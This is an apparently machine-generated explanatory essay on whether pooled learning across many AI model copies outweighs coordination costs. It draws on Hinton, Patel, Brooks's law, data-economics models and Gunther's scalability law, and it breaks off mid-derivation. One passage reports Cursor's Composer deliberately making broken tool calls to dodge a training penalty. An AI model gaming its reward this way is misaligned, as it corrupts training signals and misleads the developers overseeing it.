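# Pooled Learning and Coordination Cost in Large AI Collectives

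## What pooled learning and coordination cost are

Pooled learning is any process in which something one running copy of an AI model learns changes how the other copies behave. Coordination cost is the time and compute a group of copies loses to communication, agreement, supervision and waiting, plus the errors these cause. Both tend to grow with the size of the group. Whether pooled learning grows fast enough to outweigh coordination cost is an open question. It matters because a company that owns a capable model can run thousands or millions of copies of it.

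Pooled learning and coordination cost come up in debates about whether many copies of one AI could outcompete every rival. Doubters can point to coordination cost: armies, ministries and corporations all get harder to run as they grow, and a million AI workers would also have to avoid interfering with each other's work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave one reply, pooled learning, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a company with one central model that sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what each has learned, a more efficient version of the way Tesla's driving software learns from many drivers. Human employees can't merge what they know, so they have to teach each other, often over years. Patel was only 25% sure that his picture of such firms is roughly right.

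### Instances, weights and context windows

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and experience. When two people open a chat with the same assistant, two instances answer them. Instances that work for the same owner or towards the same goal form a collective.

Instances of one model normally run on identical weights. A neural network consists of simple units, and every connection between two units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one affects the other. Large models have billions of them, and together they hold whatever the model picked up in training. Training changes the weights through gradient updates. A training program compares the model's output with the wanted output and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss. It then works out, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. These slopes together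 make up the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. Training repeats this step many times on different examples.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, has a window of 1,000,000 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). It can learn about later events only through its window. Anything an instance works out during a conversation is also in its window, where other instances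 can't access it, and is lost when the conversation ends unless a program saves it.

### Why most deployed models do not change while they work

Most models in use in late 2026 have fixed weights, partly for a technical reason. A network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so training on new material overwrites the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large language models, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. Developers can reduce it by mixing old data in with the new, or by training a small add-on layer and leaving the base model unchanged. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that store skills outside their weights, attributes the use of fixed weights to the cost and complexity of continual updates.

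The rest of the reason is trust. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers normally train a model, freeze the weights, evaluate them for safety and capability, and only then deploy them. A model that kept learning would drift away from the version that passed the tests. Customers have a similar worry. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, said in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people rely on a model to do today what it did yesterday. A model that updated on every piece of user feedback would also learn from malicious users as readily as from honest ones.

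So products that seem to learn are mostly storing notes. Anthropic's platform for building agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) stores memories as files, and in May 2026 the company added a feature called "dreaming". According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the feature reads an existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new memory without duplicates or outdated entries, leaving the original intact. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, but gives no starting rate. Storing notes doesn't guarantee learning, though. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on sequences of related tasks and found that agents often failed to reuse what they had learned from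 earlier tasks. Systems built specifically to manage memory did worse than simply leaving past experience in the context window.

Some models' weights do change after deployment. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates the weights of its Composer model from the reactions of live users. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests for regressions and releases the new version in a cycle of about five hours. In the company's own comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The whole fleet moves to a new version together, and no instance changes in the middle of a job. Other work is still experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint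 Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November preprint in which a model edited its own weights and gained at best 6.6 percentage points on maths problems. Every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

### What counts as pooled learning

A small experiment shows pooled learning. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a financial database, and ran sixteen attempts at each task in parallel. The best-performing way of using context kept at most one attempt from each round, which all later attempts could draw on. This method raised average success on new tasks from 28.8% without any learning to 49.4%, and to 51.6% when the researchers also let the weights update. Because the experiment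 always ran sixteen attempts in parallel, it doesn't show how much the model would have gained by making one attempt at a time and learning from its own history.

People confuse pooled learning with three other things that large collectives do. The most common mistake is to confuse it with copying a trained model. If a company trains one excellent software engineer model and starts a thousand copies, all of them are excellent from the first day. This saves a huge amount of training, but the copies share only what the model learned before it was copied. If one copy finds a serious flaw in the company's test system on day thirty, the other 999 still don't know about it.

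Dividing a task among instances speeds up the work but doesn't by itself improve their skill. For example, Anthropic's platform lets a lead agent split an investigation so that one helper goes through error logs while another goes through support tickets, and the lead combines their findings. The next investigation starts from the same level of skill unless the system also stores what the helpers learned about how to investigate.

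Messages sent during a task are harder to classify because they change what the receiver does. If one helper tells another that the database is down, the second stops querying it. But the message is only in the receiver's context window, which is lost when the task ends. It becomes pooled learning once its content outlives the task and reaches instances that took no part in it. An example would be a saved note that the database goes down every Sunday night for maintenance.

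### Where coordination cost comes from

If a bank runs a thousand instances of one model to handle customer requests, coordination cost can arise in at least five ways.

Communication is the most visible coordination cost. If each of 1,000 instances wrote a daily report of 2,000 tokens and read everyone else's, each would have to read about two million tokens a day, twice what Claude Fable 5.2's context window holds. At that model's list price of $8 per million input tokens, a day's reading would cost about $16 per instance and $16,000 for the collective. Caching lowers the price to $0.20 per million tokens but doesn't enlarge the window.

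Instances have to wait when they need the same resource. If a married couple contact their bank separately about their joint account, and the account system accepts changes from one instance at a time, the instance helping one spouse waits until the other has finished. Too little communication leads to duplicated work. When the payment system fails, for example, two hundred instances each diagnose the same error message from scratch.

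Supervision takes compute that could have gone to customers. Anthropic's platform, for example, offers a separate grader with its own context window, which checks an agent's output against a written standard and sends poor work back for another pass. The grader and the extra passes both use compute, but they may well be worth it, since the company says the grader raised task success by up to 10 points in its tests.

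Pooled learning also worsens the spread of errors. Cursor's training program at first discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid the penalty. Such a habit would be a nuisance in an individual worker, but every instance has it when it is in shared weights. Jackson and colleagues had to change the training data to remove it.

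### Brooks's law and the size of firms

Worries about coordination are much older than AI agents. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this rule, now known as Brooks's law, an outrageous oversimplification, but adding people does create extra work. The newcomers need training from people who are already behind schedule, and the manager has to divide the work up again. If everyone must talk to everyone, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people, 1,225 for fifty, and 499,500 for a thousand.

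AI instances avoid part of this cost. A new copy has already completed its general training, although it may still need to be told about the project. Adding a copy still requires redividing the work and increases the number of pairs of instances that may need to coordinate.

Economists say a firm has diseconomies of scale when its cost per unit of output rises as it grows. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying it on the market. Oliver Williamson added a mechanism in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), in which each layer of management passes on only part of what the layer above intended. If 90% gets through at each of five steps, about 59% remains. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits the division of labour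 more than the size of the market does.

Patel uses Coase's argument to make the case for large AI firms. Identical copies could exchange information with almost no loss, which would make internal transactions cheaper, and firms would grow well past their present size. He does not predict that one firm would take over the whole economy, because a company that plans everything internally risks losing the external measure of success that profit and loss provide.

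### One better procedure, a thousand instances

At the bank, customers who lose a card often want to dispute a payment as well. The instances normally cancel the card and then open the dispute. The bank's software rejects disputes on cancelled cards, so an employee has to repair each case by hand. One afternoon, one instance happens to open the dispute first, and both requests go through. It takes many more steps for the other 999 instances to adopt this order.

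First, the success has to be reported back. Once the conversation ends, the instance that handled it cannot see whether the dispute held up. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) studied this stage in *Learning on the Job*, using a simulated bank with 97 customer tasks and about 700 policy documents. In one condition, the agent learned only whether it was right or wrong after each conversation. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The model's weights stayed fixed, and an external memory stored the lessons.

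The instance must then work out which of its actions, perhaps twenty of them, made the difference. Tablan and colleagues helped the agent by giving it a list of the actions that had changed the bank's records and, after corrected failures, a comparison of what it did with what it should have done. The agent then wrote one rule in a when–then form. For the lost card, the rule would be "when a customer wants to cancel a card and dispute a payment, then open the dispute first."

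A rule that a thousand instances will follow needs checking. The memory system in the study filters out malicious and low-value entries, merges duplicates and reconciles conflicts. It also ignores anything an agent tries to store mid-conversation, before the outcome is known, which keeps out mistakes the agent was confident about.

The bank can then share the rule with other instances in two ways. It can put the rule in a shared memory that all instances can search, or turn the case into training data and update the shared weights. Adding the rule to memory is quick, but another instance benefits only if it searches at the right moment, with a query that matches, and then follows what it finds. Updating the weights removes the need to search, but requires training, another round of tests and a new release.

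The memory approach worked fairly well in the simulated bank. Single-bit feedback raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent that could search all the policy documents but had no memory, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections also led to at least one success on 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. These results deserve some caution because the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Their feedback was also free of error, and the agent attempted the same 97 tasks four times, so it was largely working on problems it had already seen. A real bank gets late and contradictory feedback, and its customers rarely have exactly the same problem.

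The bank's other instances are meanwhile writing their own rules. If each adds one a day, checking every new rule against every other takes 499,500 comparisons, the same number as Brooks's pairs, though a good index would avoid most of them. Skipping this upkeep does harm too. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Experience Scaling*, let several clients add to a common store while they answered exam questions. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, and without maintenance the accumulated entries eventually began to lower performance. Condensing near-duplicates helped in most of the subjects tested, but condensing too aggressively removed detail that the model needed. And if the bank later changes its software so that disputes have to come after the cancellation, all thousand instances will get the order wrong until someone withdraws the rule.

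## The case that pooled learning outweighs coordination cost

The case for pooled learning rests on the claims that copies of a model can learn different things at the same time, that they can merge what they learn with almost no loss, and that one discovery can serve every copy because applying it doesn't use it up. If so, doubling the number of copies would double both the number of discoveries and the number of copies that use each one, making the total gain four times as large. The number of pairs that may need to coordinate would also roughly quadruple, so the gain would grow about as fast.

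Parts of this argument are older than today's language models. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) listed copying, perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills among the advantages that digital minds might have over people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion copies of one program that synchronise their databases from time to time, after which each copy knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Bostrom added that the machines must store memories in a standard format. Copies of one neural network meet this condition at first, because they have the same weights in the same places.

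### Hinton's argument from averaged weights

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton describes thousands of identical digital agents that learn from thousands of different datasets and share what they learn. Each copy computes the weight changes that would fit its own data, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes. For example, if one of two copies would lower a weight of 0.50 by 0.02 and the other would raise it by 0.01, both lower it by 0.005, to 0.495.

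For a single small step, this method loses nothing. When two copies start from identical weights and each takes half the data,

slope on all the data = (slope on the first half + slope on the second half) / 2

so the averaged update is the one that a single copy would have made after processing everything. Developers train large models in this way across thousands of chips, which makes the first two claims well established for training.

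Copies that learn separately for longer drift apart, and the equation no longer holds exactly, but averaging can still work. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained two small networks on different samples of handwritten digits. The networks' average did better on the full set of digits than either network alone when both had started from the same random weights, but worse than either when they had started from different ones. In Sana's interview *Rethinking AI's power and limits*, Hinton cautiously describes the copies doing only "a tiny bit of learning" before they share weights again.

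Sharing connection strengths directly wouldn't work for people, because every brain is different and the strengths in one would be useless in another. A teacher has to produce sentences, and the pupil has to work out what to change in their own brain so that they would have said the same thing. In Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton compares the method to a thousand people each taking a different course and all ending up knowing what everyone learned.

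His main evidence is that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person, although they have far fewer connections than a human brain. This shows that parallel learning is fast, but not that a collective learns more from the same material, since one copy that read all the text would end up knowing about as much, only far later. The text also came mostly from people, and one training program distributed it to the copies. The claim that copies could do the same with experience they gather in different jobs, without such a program, is an extrapolation.

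### Bits transmitted and knowledge gained

Hinton often expresses the advantage in bits. If a model has a trillion connections, its copies exchange "of the order of a trillion bits", he said in a 2026 interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A sentence carries about 100 bits, according to the website Stellar Moments' summary of one of his January 2026 lectures. The ratio is ten billion to one. Hinton's figure varies, however. In the abstract of his June 2025 talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, digital copies share information "millions of times" more efficiently than people.

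The factor grows with the size of the model, so a network with ten times as many weights would raise it tenfold even if its copies had learned nothing new. The bank's rule for lost cards, "open the dispute first", fits in one sentence. Sending it as a trillion weight changes would take billions of times more traffic without improving the rule. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin et al., 2018) found that 99.9% of what machines exchanged during parallel training was redundant.

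Patel raises a related doubt in a footnote to *What fully automated firms will look like*. A limit on the number of words or symbols forces the sender to compress information into insight, so AI firms may want to keep that limit.

The bandwidth matters more for skills that nobody can put into words. A driver who has learned to notice a cyclist half hidden by a van can't write down how, and a thousand pages of advice would not teach a novice to do it. But a copy of a model gains the skill when it receives the weights. Hinton's comparison is fair for lessons of this kind, even though the number of bits is a poor measure of how much the copies have gained.

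### One discovery, many users

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A lorry is rival and a recipe isn't. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied this distinction to data in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Any number of firms can train on the same driving records at once, and the records are as good afterwards as they were before. In their model, a firm's output depends on its labour L and on the data D it can use:

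output = D^η × L

The exponent η, which lies between zero and one, measures how much data matters. If labour and data both double, output more than doubles, so larger pools have an advantage. Jones and Tonetti also show that separate firms may miss this advantage because they hoard data for fear of helping a competitor. A company that owns all the copies has no such reason to keep them from sharing.

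A lesson is still available to other copies after one copy uses it. This is as well established as anything in this argument, but the lesson may lose its value as more copies use it. If a thousand copies all trade on the same mispriced share, the first few trades correct the price and the rest earn nothing.

### How the gain could grow with the square of N

Suppose each instance at the bank finds one useful lesson every hundred days, and each lesson saves every instance one minute a day. Ten instances find a lesson every ten days, and it saves them ten minutes a day between them. On average, then, each day of learning adds one minute to the group's daily saving. A thousand instances find ten lessons a day, and each lesson saves 1,000 minutes a day, so each day of learning adds 10,000 minutes. The collective is 100 times larger and its gain is 10,000 times larger. In general, if each of N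 instances finds λ lessons a day and each lesson saves v minutes a day per user,

added daily saving = λN × vN = λvN²

Pairwise coordination cost grows at almost the same rate. If every pair of instances needs one second a day to stay consistent, a thousand instances spend 499,500 seconds, or 8,325 minutes, a day on it. The first day's lessons save more time than that. On the second day the instances find ten more lessons, and the daily saving rises to 20,000 minutes while coordination still takes 8,325. The best argument for pooled learning is that lessons accumulate for as long as they remain true, while the time needed to stay consistent is the same each day.

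If the benefit of pooled learning and the coordination cost both grow with the square of the number of instances, the benefit is hardly more likely to outweigh the cost with a thousand instances than with ten. The outcome then depends on how often an instance learns something useful, how valuable that lesson is, how long it stays useful, and how much effort each pair of instances spends coordinating.

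The square is also the most speculative part of the case. Neither Hinton's argument about weights nor Patel's essay includes it, and the growth in the bank example can't continue for long. Each instance saves ten more minutes every day than it did the day before, so after 144 days it would be saving all 1,440 minutes of the day. The growth could continue only if the collective kept finding new kinds of work to improve.

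Jones and Tonetti's equation gives a weaker result. If each of N instances contributes one unit of labour and one of data, output is N^(1+η). Output grows with the square of N only if η is one, meaning that doubling the pool of data doubles every instance's output. With an η of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, a hundredfold larger collective produces about 158 times as much. That is still more than a hundred separate instances would produce, but the collective can lose far less output to coordination before the advantage disappears.

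### Patel's automated firm

Patel applies the argument to a whole company. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, sees filtered reports and dashboards and can't follow what some 200,000 employees are doing. The central model in Patel's hypothetical firm, "mega-Sundar", would learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision that its copies see. He expects it to do better than Tesla's gradient updates and averaging. The copies could send explicit summaries, exchange their internal representations, or make targeted edits to particular weights.

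Patel also expects coordination costs to fall. Copies of one manager could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, and the copies would not pursue private aims at the company's expense. Some cost would remain at the centre, however. He thinks it could be worth Google spending $100 billion a year to run mega-Sundar, and any part of that spent supervising copies would be a coordination cost.

Patel uses human history to support the link between numbers and discoveries. He quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as collective brains and traces differences in their inventiveness largely to how easily information spreads through them. Patel adds that population size is the key input, citing historical data that he doesn't identify. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) contains the best-known evidence of this kind. Rising seas at the end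 of the last ice age cut several populations off from one another. By about 1500, the largest population, in Europe, Asia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by those in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

Kremer's ranking fits Patel's claim, but it covers a handful of regions that differed in many ways besides population. The people in them also differed from one another in ways that copies of one model don't. The step from human populations to AI firms is therefore an analogy, which is consistent with Patel's 25% confidence in his overall picture.

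If this is right, a firm with a lead in experience would be hard to catch. Patel points out that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, but it can't get the driving model or the hours of driving used to train it without stealing them.

### The premises that opponents dispute

The first dispute is whether deployed copies learn at all. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), considers large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence and puts his hopes in agents that learn continually while in use, as The Tech (2026) reported from one of his lectures. A critic of Hinton objects in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?") that today's models don't learn in real time. Cursor's five-hour update cycle comes close, but a central training program does the learning, not the copies.

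In the Sana interview, Hinton himself describes an obstacle to letting each copy change as it works. Providers process many conversations together through one set of weights because chips are much more efficient that way, and they couldn't do this if the weights changed temporarily with each input. A collective whose members each had their own changing weights could learn more but would cost more to run.

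Opponents also doubt that copies can merge their lessons cleanly. The OhmyNews critic asks what happens when one server's experience calls for a lower weight and another's for a higher one. Averaging produces a compromise, such as the weight of 0.495 above, that may suit neither job. If only one instance in a thousand meets anything like the lost-card case, plain averaging also shrinks its proposed change to a thousandth of its size. The training program could replay the case many times, or Patel's summaries and targeted edits could preserve the full lesson, but he gives no evidence that these would work across a large firm.

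Not every lesson is useful to every copy, either. An instance that handles mortgages gains nothing from the rule about lost cards. This objection applies especially to Patel's firm, because he expects its copies to be highly specialised, and the more they specialise, the fewer of them can use any one discovery. In 2006, Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly raised a similar objection to Metcalfe's law, the rule that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. They argued that most pairs of users have little to offer each other, and proposed that value grows much more slowly, in proportion to n log n for n users.

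The assumption that discoveries grow in proportion to N is just as contested. Hinton's thousand students learn a thousand subjects because each takes a different course. A bank's customers aren't sorted this way, so hundreds of instances may discover the same fault at about the same time. Hinton also concedes in the Valence interview that people still learn better than models from limited data. If a model needs fifty cases to learn what a bank clerk learns from one, fifty copies would have to pool one case each to match the clerk, though all fifty would then know it.

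## The case that coordination cost outweighs pooled learning

Sceptics can accept that copies of a model learn from one another and still expect the effort of coordination to outweigh the benefit. Economists who model data find that each further observation eventually adds less than the last, while keeping a growing group consistent gets no easier. Researchers who pair AI agents find that able agents still spoil each other's work. Commenters on the web forum LessWrong doubt that identical copies would bring back varied experience. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that copies adapted to different jobs can easily become one mind again.

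### Why returns to data rise and then fall

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, treat data as raw material for prediction. A firm has to choose how to produce, for example how much stock to order, and the best choice depends on conditions that drift over time. The firm never sees these conditions directly, but every sale gives it a noisy reading of them. The closer its choice comes to the best one, the better its product. In the simplest version of the model,

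expected quality = maximum quality − 1/Ω − σ²

Here Ω is the firm's stock of knowledge, defined as the precision of its forecast, which is one divided by the expected squared error. Each reading adds a fixed amount to Ω. The last term, σ², is randomness that the firm can't predict, however much data it has.

Suppose the maximum quality is 10 and σ² is 1. A firm with an Ω of 0.25 makes a product of quality 5. Doubling Ω to 0.5 raises quality to 7, doubling it again raises quality to 8, and a third doubling raises it to 8.5. Each doubling takes twice as many readings as the one before and brings half the improvement. Quality can never exceed 9, because forecast error can't fall below zero and the random part stays.

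Returns can still increase at first, because sales produce data. A firm with little data makes a poor product, so it sells little and learns slowly. As its forecasts improve, its product gets better and it sells more, and each extra sale provides another reading. While data is scarce, this feedback can outweigh the falling value of each reading, and knowledge then grows along an S-shaped curve. This requires, among other things, that prices are high enough and that data systems are cheap enough to build up. Otherwise, returns diminish from the start.

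Old readings also lose value as conditions drift, and a well-informed firm loses proportionally more. If nothing new comes in, the share of its knowledge that a firm keeps from one period to the next is

share kept = 1/(ρ² + dΩ)

where ρ measures how persistent conditions are and d how much they drift. With ρ at 1 and d at 0.1, a firm with an Ω of 1 keeps 91% of its knowledge, while a firm with an Ω of 10 keeps only half. Knowing very exactly where things stood yesterday is of limited use if they have moved since. This weakens the claim that a collective's lessons keep piling up while its daily coordination cost stays the same.

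Farboodi and Veldkamp leave out coordination cost, so the sceptic has to add it. If each pair of instances spends one second a day coordinating, each of the bank's thousand instances spends about eight minutes a day on it. If pooled lessons could never save an instance more than two hours a day, then at about 14,400 instances coordination would take up the whole saving. But a collective that splits into separate teams has far fewer pairs to keep consistent, so the argument depends on how much of the work has to be consistent across the whole collective.

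*Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data* (2021) models a different limit, in which consumers' privacy concerns bound what data can add to growth. Farboodi and Veldkamp themselves describe an important exception to their own limit, which is that growth can continue if a firm uses data for research, because each discovery can add to quality permanently. A firm can't improve a forecast of tomorrow's call volume once it is perfect, but it can keep using a better way of handling calls while it looks for the next one.

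In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that data used to train AI doesn't depreciate and that data from one task can improve performance on others. Returns to data still diminish in their model, and with a fixed stock of capital, the last tasks done by people take a very long time to automate. But if the economy can also accumulate capital, output explodes in finite time, even when returns to data diminish steeply. Diminishing returns therefore don't make the sceptical case unless coordination cost also keeps growing.

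### Two instances, one file

Suppose two instances of the same model work on a bank's payment software. One has to make it refuse any payment above $500. The other has to let customers pay in foreign currencies, which the software will convert to dollars. Both need to change the same few lines of one file, and each makes its change correctly in its own copy. A program that combines the two copies may find two different replacements for the same line and stop. Or it may combine them without reporting an error, but put the limit check before the currency conversion. The bank then refuses a payment of 40,000 yen, worth less than $400, because 40,000 is more than 500.

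A better shared model would not prevent two instances' edits from clashing. Suppose each instance makes a mistake of its own in 10% of jobs, and the two edits clash in 40%. The combined file then works in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49%, of cases. If pooled learning cuts each instance's mistakes to 1%, the figure rises to 59%. Even with no such mistakes, it would be only 60%.

Skill is knowledge of how to do a job well, and it carries over from one job to the next. Agreement on action means agreeing who does which part of the current job, and in what order. Past lessons can't provide it, because the two instances had nothing to agree on until they got their tasks. They can learn a rule such as "check whether anyone else is editing the file", but they still have to check every time.

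In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue from experiments with pairs of coding agents that coordination, rather than coding ability, is a central bottleneck. With the leading 2025 models they tested, two agents succeeded about half as often as one agent that did both jobs. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. One pair agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

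### How far shared conventions help

Copies of one model may need fewer messages than people do. In the LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) argues that copies will collaborate better than humans because their identical weights let every copy understand text that any other copy writes. Shared training could also make some of that text unnecessary by giving all copies the same conventions. If every instance has learned to convert currencies before applying limits, and to let the lower task number go first, the two instances at the bank can avoid their clash without discussing it.

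But a convention only covers situations that training has prepared the copies for, and following it requires current information. An instance can't give way to a lower task number unless it can see that another instance is working on the file, and once it gives way, it has to wait. Identical training can even make coordination harder, because two copies that reason in the same way from the same information may both offer to go second, or both start on the same part of the job. They need something that differs between them, such as the task number, to break the tie.

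A commenter on devrandom's post also doubted that copies would always understand one another. The commenter sometimes couldn't follow code they had written the night before, and expected language models to have the same trouble with text taken out of its original context. Copies share weights but not context windows. So conventions could save a lot of communication in routine work, where the same clashes recur, but they would help much less on a new project, where the instances first have to find out what they disagree about.

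### A million identical twins

The forum post *How large of an army could you make with the first 'human-level' AGIs?* estimates that in 2050 the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run about a million copies of it, each at 100 times human speed. devrandom reached a similar number for current hardware, estimating that a cluster of 24,000 chips, the size Meta used to train Llama 3, could run about 1.2 million copies of that model at 40 tokens a second.

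One reader expected AI copies trained on nearly the same data to think so alike that together they would be no more creative than a single AI with more capacity. A commenter on devrandom's post warned that a million or more identical twins "might all share certain weaknesses or blind spots."

Suppose each of a thousand reviewers has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw in a bank's security. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will almost certainly notice it. But if they all look in the same places and overlook the same things, the chance that any of them notices it stays close to 1%. Pooling their findings wouldn't help, since they all found the same things.

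The same problem affects what a collective can learn from its own work. The bank's instances all used to cancel a lost card before disputing the payment. They could not learn from each other that the opposite order worked, because none of them had tried it.

The defenders' simplest reply, that a million copies of one capable person could still get a great deal done, is true but concerns the amount of work rather than the amount of learning. A better reply is that a model trained on the writing of billions of people may contain many different ways of thinking, and that copies can develop differently as they work on different problems. Customers also add variety, since an instance that handles mortgages and one that handles fraud will see different things even if they started out identical. The objection is therefore strongest where instances choose for themselves what to try, as in research,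 and weaker where the cases they receive already differ. Researchers can measure how much the experience of copies overlaps in practice.

Letting copies develop differently has a price, though. The more they diverge, the harder it becomes to combine them again.

### Merging copies that have diverged

This problem came up in a debate about emulated minds, software that would reproduce a human brain closely enough to do almost any job a person can. Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. One advantage of such a group would be better internal coordination. A central emulation could keep the members' values the same by sending out copies that exist only briefly.

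Hanson replied that this arrangement could greatly reduce innovation. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to combine their adaptations in one mind. The copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the copy that specializes in it. Finding and removing differences in values could also take a lot of resources. Even if sharing values were worth it, he argued, this would only justify somewhat larger groups than exist today, not a single worldwide group.

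The same disagreement came up in the comments on devrandom's post, this time about language models. One commenter argued that catastrophic forgetting also limits fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a particular task. In the commenter's view, a million separately fine-tuned models probably couldn't be merged into one model of the same size that does all million tasks as well as the separate models do.

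Another commenter answered that a fine-tune is only a series of gradient updates, which parallel training already combines, even when some chips use slightly outdated weights. This commenter imagined millions of instances doing ordinary work, each sending a few kilobytes of text to a central cluster of a few thousand chips whenever it encountered a new or difficult case. The cluster would train on these cases continually and send out small updates, so hardly any instance would be more than a few hours behind. The sceptic objected that the chips in a training run all learn from the same mixture of data, while a genetics model and a programming model learn from different data. The reply was that specialised models could still share updates within their own family.

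The central cluster is a realistic design, and Cursor already does something like it for one kind of work. But it avoids the problem of merging diverged copies without solving it. It trains one model on the experience of all the copies, so they stay the same and the collective gives up the specialists Hanson had in mind. The specialised families keep some of the specialists, but lessons no longer reach every copy.

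Merging has had some success, however, with small numbers of closely related models. *Model Merging: A Survey* describes research on networks trained further from the same base, which found that performance did not drop much along a straight line between their weights. The average of two such networks lies halfway along that line, which helps explain why averaging often works. *Model Merging — a biased overview* reports that ByteDance found merging useful in training large language models. The Information reports that Sakana AI combined a Japanese language model with a mathematics model to get one that was good at maths problems in Japanese. It also reports that merging had been considered a "black art" because developers often had to guess how much weight to give each model. Merging thousands of copies that had each spent months in a different job would be much harder.

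### If pooling were free and instantaneous

If any lesson one instance learned could reach all the others at once, without loss or overhead, the argument about merging would no longer apply, because the problem it raises would be solved.

Returns to data would still diminish, because a firm learns less from the thousandth reading of the same quantity than from the tenth, however fast the readings arrive. Copies would still act alike, and probably more so, because instances that immediately share every lesson have less chance to develop differently. But these effects only limit how much a collective gains from pooling, and even a small gain would be worth having if coordination cost were also zero.

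If pooling were free, only the argument about agreement on action would still hold in full, because the coordination cost it identifies would remain. Two instances that share every lesson can still need to change the same line of a file. If each instance also knew at every moment what all the others were doing, they would need no messages, and a convention could decide which of the two goes first. The other would still have to wait for the line or find something else to do.

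## A model of when each side wins

Computer engineers have a formula, the universal scalability law, for how coordination cost grows with the size of a system. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, introduced it in 1993 for machines with several tightly linked processors. He later extended it to clusters of separate machines, as he recounts in *How to Quantify Scalability*. Adding a term for pooled learning to the formula shows when each side is right.

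### Gunther's universal scalability law

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, gives the law for any number of processors. With N instances in place of processors, it reads

output = N / (1 + c(N − 1) + kN(N − 1))

Output here is a multiple of what one instance produces alone. The contention cost c comes from queuing for shared resources, and the pairwise cost k comes from keeping every pair of instances consistent. If both are zero, a thousand instances produce a thousand times as much as one.

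Suppose a customer request at a bank takes an instance 100 minutes, including one minute in an account system that serves one instance at a time. Then c, the share of the work that has to go through the queue, is 0.01. However many instances the bank runs, the account system can't finish more than one request a minute, which is 100 times the output of a lone instance. In general, with no pairwise cost, output levels off at 1/c. This part of the formula is Amdahl's law (1967). It underestimates the output of small groups because Gunther's derivation assumes that all the instances join the queue at the same moment. Under that assumption, 100 instances produce about 50 times as much as one, while perfectly staggered requests would allow 100 times as much.

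The pairwise cost does more damage. Suppose a job takes one instance 100 hours. A group can split it evenly, but each instance has to spend six minutes with every other instance to make their parts fit together. The job then takes

100/N + 0.1(N − 1) hours

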